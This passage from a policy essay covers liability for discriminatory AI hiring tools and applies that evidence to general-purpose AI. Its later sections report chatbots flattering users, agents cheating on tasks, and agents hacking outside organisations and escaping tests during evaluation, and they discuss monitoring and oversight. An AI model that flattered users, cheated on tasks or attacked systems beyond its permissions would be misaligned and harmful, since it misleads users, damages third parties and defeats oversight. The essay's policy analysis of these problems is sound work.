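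Lin has scheduled a hearing on both of Workday's motions for March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. By the time one does, Workday may have replaced the versions that evaluated many of these applicants.

### Arbitration clauses

Even if a model provides the common practice that *Dukes* required, an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, can prevent a group suit. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court let employers use these clauses to make workers bring claims one at a time. These clauses can also bind job applicants. The clause the Court enforced in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001) was part of a job application.

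Individual arbitration is a poor fit for disparate impact claims. An applicant would have to pay for a statistical study of the whole system to recover one person's lost wages, and a win would not require the vendor to change the model for anyone else. The EEOC can sue even if a worker signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency is not a party to it, but it has told its staff to close charges that rest only on disparate impact.

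An employer's arbitration clause doesn't automatically protect its vendor, because the applicant made the agreement with the employer. A vendor could try to use the clause as the employer's agent, but it would then have to claim to be an agent, which Workday has denied being for years. It would be simpler for the vendor to add its own clause. Mobley, who sued Workday, had to create a username and password on its platform to apply for jobs, and a vendor could require applicants to accept arbitration at that step. Courts would still have to decide whether applicants had really agreed.

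### Rules that divide duties between vendor and deployer

California's employment rules on automated decisions make both companies responsible. A company that screens applicants for an employer, even through software, counts as the employer's agent, and agents count as employers. Employers and other covered companies must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which should spare future plaintiffs some of the difficulties Mobley faced.

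Courts can also weigh how good a company's bias tests were and what it did about the results, so a company that found and fixed a flaw can use that record in its defense. But to rely on its tests in court, it generally has to give up the legal privilege that keeps them confidential. An employer that leases its model has fewer ways to fix a flaw. It can test its own applicants' scores, but if it finds a disparity, it can only change its cutoff, stop using the tool or complain to the vendor.

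Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required both vendors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A vendor that learned its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

Providing the new version's notices, explanations and human reviews is most naturally the deployer's job, since the deployer deals with the applicant. A reviewer might reverse one applicant's rejection, but the model would treat the next applicant the same way. If many applicants asked for reviews, the cost might lead employers to press their vendor to fix the model, but only if reviewers overturned enough decisions to reveal a pattern.

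The European Union's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the responsibility on the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't remove this liability through a contract.

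Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Under the new directive, they lose that defense if they still controlled software updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. A vendor that learns its product has become unsafe therefore has a reason to repair it after the sale. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A similar presumption would give an American vendor a strong reason to help plaintiffs get the data they need.

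However, the directive would not help someone in Mobley's position. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination alone. To make a hiring vendor liable in this way, lawmakers would have to extend the same approach to discrimination and define a defect in a hiring model, which is harder than defining one in a brake.

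### Contracts that shift the bill

A vendor and its customers can use a contract to try to divide the cost of discrimination claims between themselves, whoever the law holds liable to applicants. Humma, an employment lawyer, warns employers that they may be liable for a tool they bought and advises them to check what their contracts say about liability. A vendor might promise to reimburse its customers, but software contracts often cap such payments, sometimes at a year's fees. A contract can also require the customer to reimburse the vendor.

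The terms determine whether anyone makes the $4 million repair. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 employers has about a 1% chance of paying $2 million over five years, so about ten are likely to pay. The table compares five arrangements, assuming the total bill stays the same.

| Who pays | Vendor's expected cost | Each employer's expected cost | Does the vendor repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
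| Employers alone | $0 | $20,000 | No |
| Employers, with up to $100,000 back from the vendor per claim | $1 million | $19,000 | No |
| Employers, with up to $500,000 back from the vendor per claim | $5 million | $15,000 | Yes |
| Vendor alone | $20 million | $0 | Yes |
| Vendor, with full reimbursement by employers | $0 | $20,000 | No |

Even if a court holds vendors liable, they may not fix their systems if their contracts make customers cover the full cost of that liability. A large employer might refuse such a term, but a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

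In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* that an employer that has to pay for discrimination under Title VII has no federal right to make a union that shared the blame pay part of the cost. An employer would probably have the same difficulty recovering money from an AI vendor, unless their contract provides for it.

Some courts won't enforce a contract that shifts the entire cost of discrimination liability to another company. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment owner recover from its architect the cost of settling a disability access suit. The judges reasoned that an owner who could pass on the entire cost would have less reason to obey the law. If courts applied that reasoning to hiring software, a liable vendor couldn't pass its entire cost to its customers, so it would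 still have a reason to fix the software. But an employer that lost a suit couldn't pass its entire cost to the vendor either, so applicants would still need a way to sue the vendor directly.

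## Applying the evidence to general-purpose AI systems

Discrimination law applies to a chatbot that an employer uses to score résumés, just as it does to any other hiring tool. But most complaints about general-purpose AI systems concern other behavior. Chatbots flatter their users, state falsehoods with confidence and sometimes harm people in distress. Agents cheat on tasks, and in 2026 some broke into other organizations' computers.

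Laws against discrimination could be enforced because outcomes could be counted and compared between groups, victims could be identified, and discrimination was well established as illegal. The employment evidence is a better guide to AI flaws that share more of these features.

### Counting outcomes and finding a comparison

A hiring decision is a yes or a no, so anyone with the records can calculate an impact ratio. Cheating on tasks is nearly as easy to count, at least in tests like Gray Swan's. Flattery is harder to count because some praise is deserved, but a tester can borrow the design of an audit study. She submits the same business plan many times, saying half the time that she wrote it and half the time that a stranger did. If the chatbot recommends investing 60% of the time when she says the plan is hers and 40% when she says it is a stranger's, the quality of the plan can't explain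 the difference.

The impact ratio doesn't work here, because a chatbot that flatters everyone equally would score a perfect 1. Testers need another standard, such as how people behave. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Testers can also compare a product with its earlier versions or its rivals, though rivals are a poor standard if they all share the flaw.

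Rare but severe harms are the hardest to count. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 100,000 got a dangerous reply each week, that would be 5,000 people a week. An outside tester would have to simulate about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing one such reply. The company already has the real conversations, so an inspector with access to its records could learn much more than an outside tester. But people tell chatbots things they would never put in a job application, so the inspector would have to follow strict privacy rules.

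### Victims who don't notice or don't mind

A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination, but she knows she didn't get the job. A chatbot user, by contrast, may be delighted to be flattered. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies as better and had more trust in the model that wrote them. A vendor can therefore lose business by fixing a flaw that its customers like.

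Employers have made a similar argument. Pan American World Airways defended hiring only women as flight attendants partly by arguing that passengers preferred them, and a federal appeals court rejected that defense in 1971. But the victims in that case were the men who wanted the jobs. When an AI system flatters a user, the customer and the victim are usually the same person, which makes it harder to justify overriding the customer's preference.

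Organizations that AI agents have hacked are easier to identify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But outsiders may depend on the developer to tell them what happened. OpenAI officials reportedly knew for weeks before the public did that their agents had hacked a German website (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

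### What the law already forbids

Flattery isn't illegal in itself, and the law on more serious flaws is unsettled. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that two existing kinds of law could hold AI companies accountable for their agents' attacks (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). These are the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors.

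Product liability is another possibility. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a court let such a claim proceed against the developer of a Character.AI chatbot. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for this kind of liability, says courts are unsure whether AI models count as products. It also says developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't fix the model. Under the same arrangement, nobody repaired the résumé screen in the example of the 1,000 employers.

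The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that "no one could be liable under current law" if an agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Discrimination law had a similar gap until *Griggs* allowed cases without proof of intent.

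The employment record is relevant even though AI law is unsettled, because discrimination law was also vague in 1964. Employers used that vagueness to write their own standards, which judges later accepted. AI companies may be starting to do the same. Roll Call reported that their executives signed a commitment to certain safety values in September 2026, and that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding."

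The employment evidence therefore applies best to cheating and hacking, which people can count and whose victims object, and least well to flattery.

### Four changes to deployed systems

Companies respond to criticism with repairs, restrictions or announcements, which are easy to confuse. A repair removes the flaw, a restriction leaves it in the model but limits who can encounter it or what they can ask for, and an announcement only promises a change.

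| Product | Pressure that came first | Main change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (flattery) | Complaints from users and experts, April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update, April 2025 | Partial repair |
| ChatGPT (teenagers) | Lawsuit over a 16-year-old's death, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | Restriction |
| Character.AI (teenagers) | Lawsuits from October 2024, then questions from regulators | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Restriction |
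| Grok (sexualized images) | Two countries' blocks and a British investigation, January 2026 | Limits on editing photos of real people, January 2026 | Restriction |

The flattery case is the best documented. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. An update to its GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes together seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

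OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns.

OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on April 25. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. By April 27 OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted within days, without waiting for a court or regulator. But anyone could see the flaw, and the company had the previous version ready, so the repair probably cost very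 little.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update to GPT-4o was also an incomplete fix. The company didn't publish a measurement of flattery before and after the withdrawal, but when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from over 14% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The higher figure was for the version of GPT-4o then in use, so the withdrawal had not removed the older tendency to flatter. Retraining reduced it by more than half, at least on the company's own test.

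OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

In May 2025 the company had also promised to add flattery tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception block a launch. The figures it published for GPT-5 suggest it kept the promise to test, but they don't show whether it would delay a popular product because of a bad result.

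Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, changed more slowly. A Florida mother sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company added warnings and a separate model for teenagers, but didn't end open-ended chat for minors until November 2025. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the decision. The ban protects teenagers whom the company correctly identifies, but those who pass as adults can still use the chatbot.

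OpenAI moved faster after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it on August 26, 2025. It released parental controls on September 29. In October it reported that retraining had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and other mental health emergencies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI was trying to repair the system as well as restrict it, but again only the company measured the results. Some officials aren't satisfied, since the attorneys general sued a year later, although their claims may concern older versions.

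Outsiders did retest Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into the social network X, where much of this happened. X first limited image editing on the network to paying subscribers, then said on January 14 that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. They got sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, while rival chatbots refused the same requests.

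Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such images. The company had fixed the problem mainly in public view, which fits the finding that sued employers changed most at headquarters. The rivals' refusals show that a much better safeguard was possible.

These cases are well known, so companies probably respond less often than they suggest. Publicity or regulators played a visible part in all four, and I expect a less famous product to change more slowly. The sums at stake were rarely known in advance, so the cases are little help in estimating how large a penalty would have to be.

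### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the old compliance review. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, without waiting for a victim to complain. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can also make a developer's offer to fix a problem legally binding, much as a judge does with a consent decree.

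Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion. Under the 1991 caps, 4,000 workers would each have to win the maximum from a large employer to reach that sum.

The first major test may involve the hacking incidents. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026, and formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarizes. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

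The companies have a plausible defense, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission could inspect a finished model but might have no power over the tests in which it escaped.

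Strong legal powers also don't guarantee effective enforcement. Federal inspections of American contractors had no measurable effect after 2000, although the agency could still ask for hiring data and seek debarment. The Commission's results will probably depend on whether it tests models and checks them again after a fix, or mostly collects documents.

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, Stanciuc reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it later gave the developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If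 developers choose and pay those auditors, they will have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors who measured factory pollution in Gujarat.

None of the three main proposals before Congress had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Rules on release |
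|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to inspecting a firm's conduct instead of its paperwork. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so they might catch the kind of failure that the EU's research exemption could leave out. The bill would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power to stop a dangerous model would start almost immediately, but most other measures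 would take 18 months, during which several generations of models could appear.

States may act sooner. In November 2026, California released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The liability proposals differ in whom they protect and what a victim has to prove. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover a company that an AI agent hacked, but probably not a user whom a chatbot flattered or misled. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

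Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. A recklessness standard could discourage companies from testing, as the rule on punitive damages in employment law can. Under Trahan's approach, ignorance would not be a defense, although a test report could still help a victim prove what caused the harm.

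An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would divide liability between developers and deployers. It would let people sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The lawsuit would then target the company able to retrain the model.

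### Whether liability would drive out useful systems

Critics of liability worry that companies will withdraw useful products instead of repairing them. There is some evidence for this worry in employment law, where the Americans with Disabilities Act appears to have reduced the hiring of disabled people. Character.AI's ban also cut off teenagers who used the chatbot harmlessly.

The danger is greatest when a company earns much less from a product than its users gain. Suppose a chatbot brings in $5 a year from each teenage user, and on average gives each one $100 worth of help and causes $10 in harm. A company that has to pay for the harm loses $5 per user and will shut the service down, even though teenagers are on average $90 better off with it. It might charge them more instead, but many teenagers can't pay.

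Lawmakers can reduce this risk by tying liability to the failure to make a workable repair. Disparate impact law does this when it holds employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. In many states, product liability similarly depends on whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design. Under such a rule, a company could keep offering a chatbot that was as safe as anyone knew how to make it, but Grok's owner would struggle to explain why Grok accepted requests that its rivals were able to refuse. Victims of an unavoidable flaw would get nothing, however, which is one reason Ohm and others favor strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was.

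### Whether companies would repair only what testers measure

A company under pressure to improve a score may improve little else. Some face-analysis vendors may have done this when they fixed the task that researchers had tested. The risk is greater with general-purpose systems because they do so many things. For example, a developer could train a chatbot to stop praising bad business plans while it still praises bad medical decisions.

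This is a good reason to vary the tests and keep some of them secret, but not to stop measuring. OpenAI's launch tests for its April 2025 update didn't measure flattery, and the company released a flattering model. Expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, so evidence from outside standard tests is valuable too. A regulator could require developers to record testers' warnings and explain any decision to launch despite them. Some developers would then discourage testers from writing warnings down, so inspectors would also need to interview the testers.

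Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended to the Senate that evaluators work inside AI companies during development and that companies preserve their agents' written reasoning. Evaluators inside a company could look for flaws that no public test covers. But given Google's accidental experiment, they shouldn't rely on the written reasoning alone.

### Flaws with no known repair

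An employer can usually stop using a bad test, but an AI developer may not know how to make a model that never cheats or states a falsehood. Even the best model in Gray Swan's ranking cheated occasionally. Penalties can't make developers eliminate these behaviors if no one knows how to do it.

It can still affect what the company does in the meantime. A developer that pays for the harm has a reason to fund research into a repair, and to restrict the system until it finds one. For example, an agent that sometimes attacks other computers does less damage without internet access. The wide gap between the best and worst models in that ranking also suggests that "no known repair" is often an exaggeration.

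The objection is strongest for flaws that could cause a disaster. If an agent could do more damage than its developer could pay for, the developer would have the same weak incentive to prevent it as any judgment-proof firm. Damages would also come too late to prevent the harm. For those flaws, the power to inspect a model and block its release matters more than the size of the penalty.
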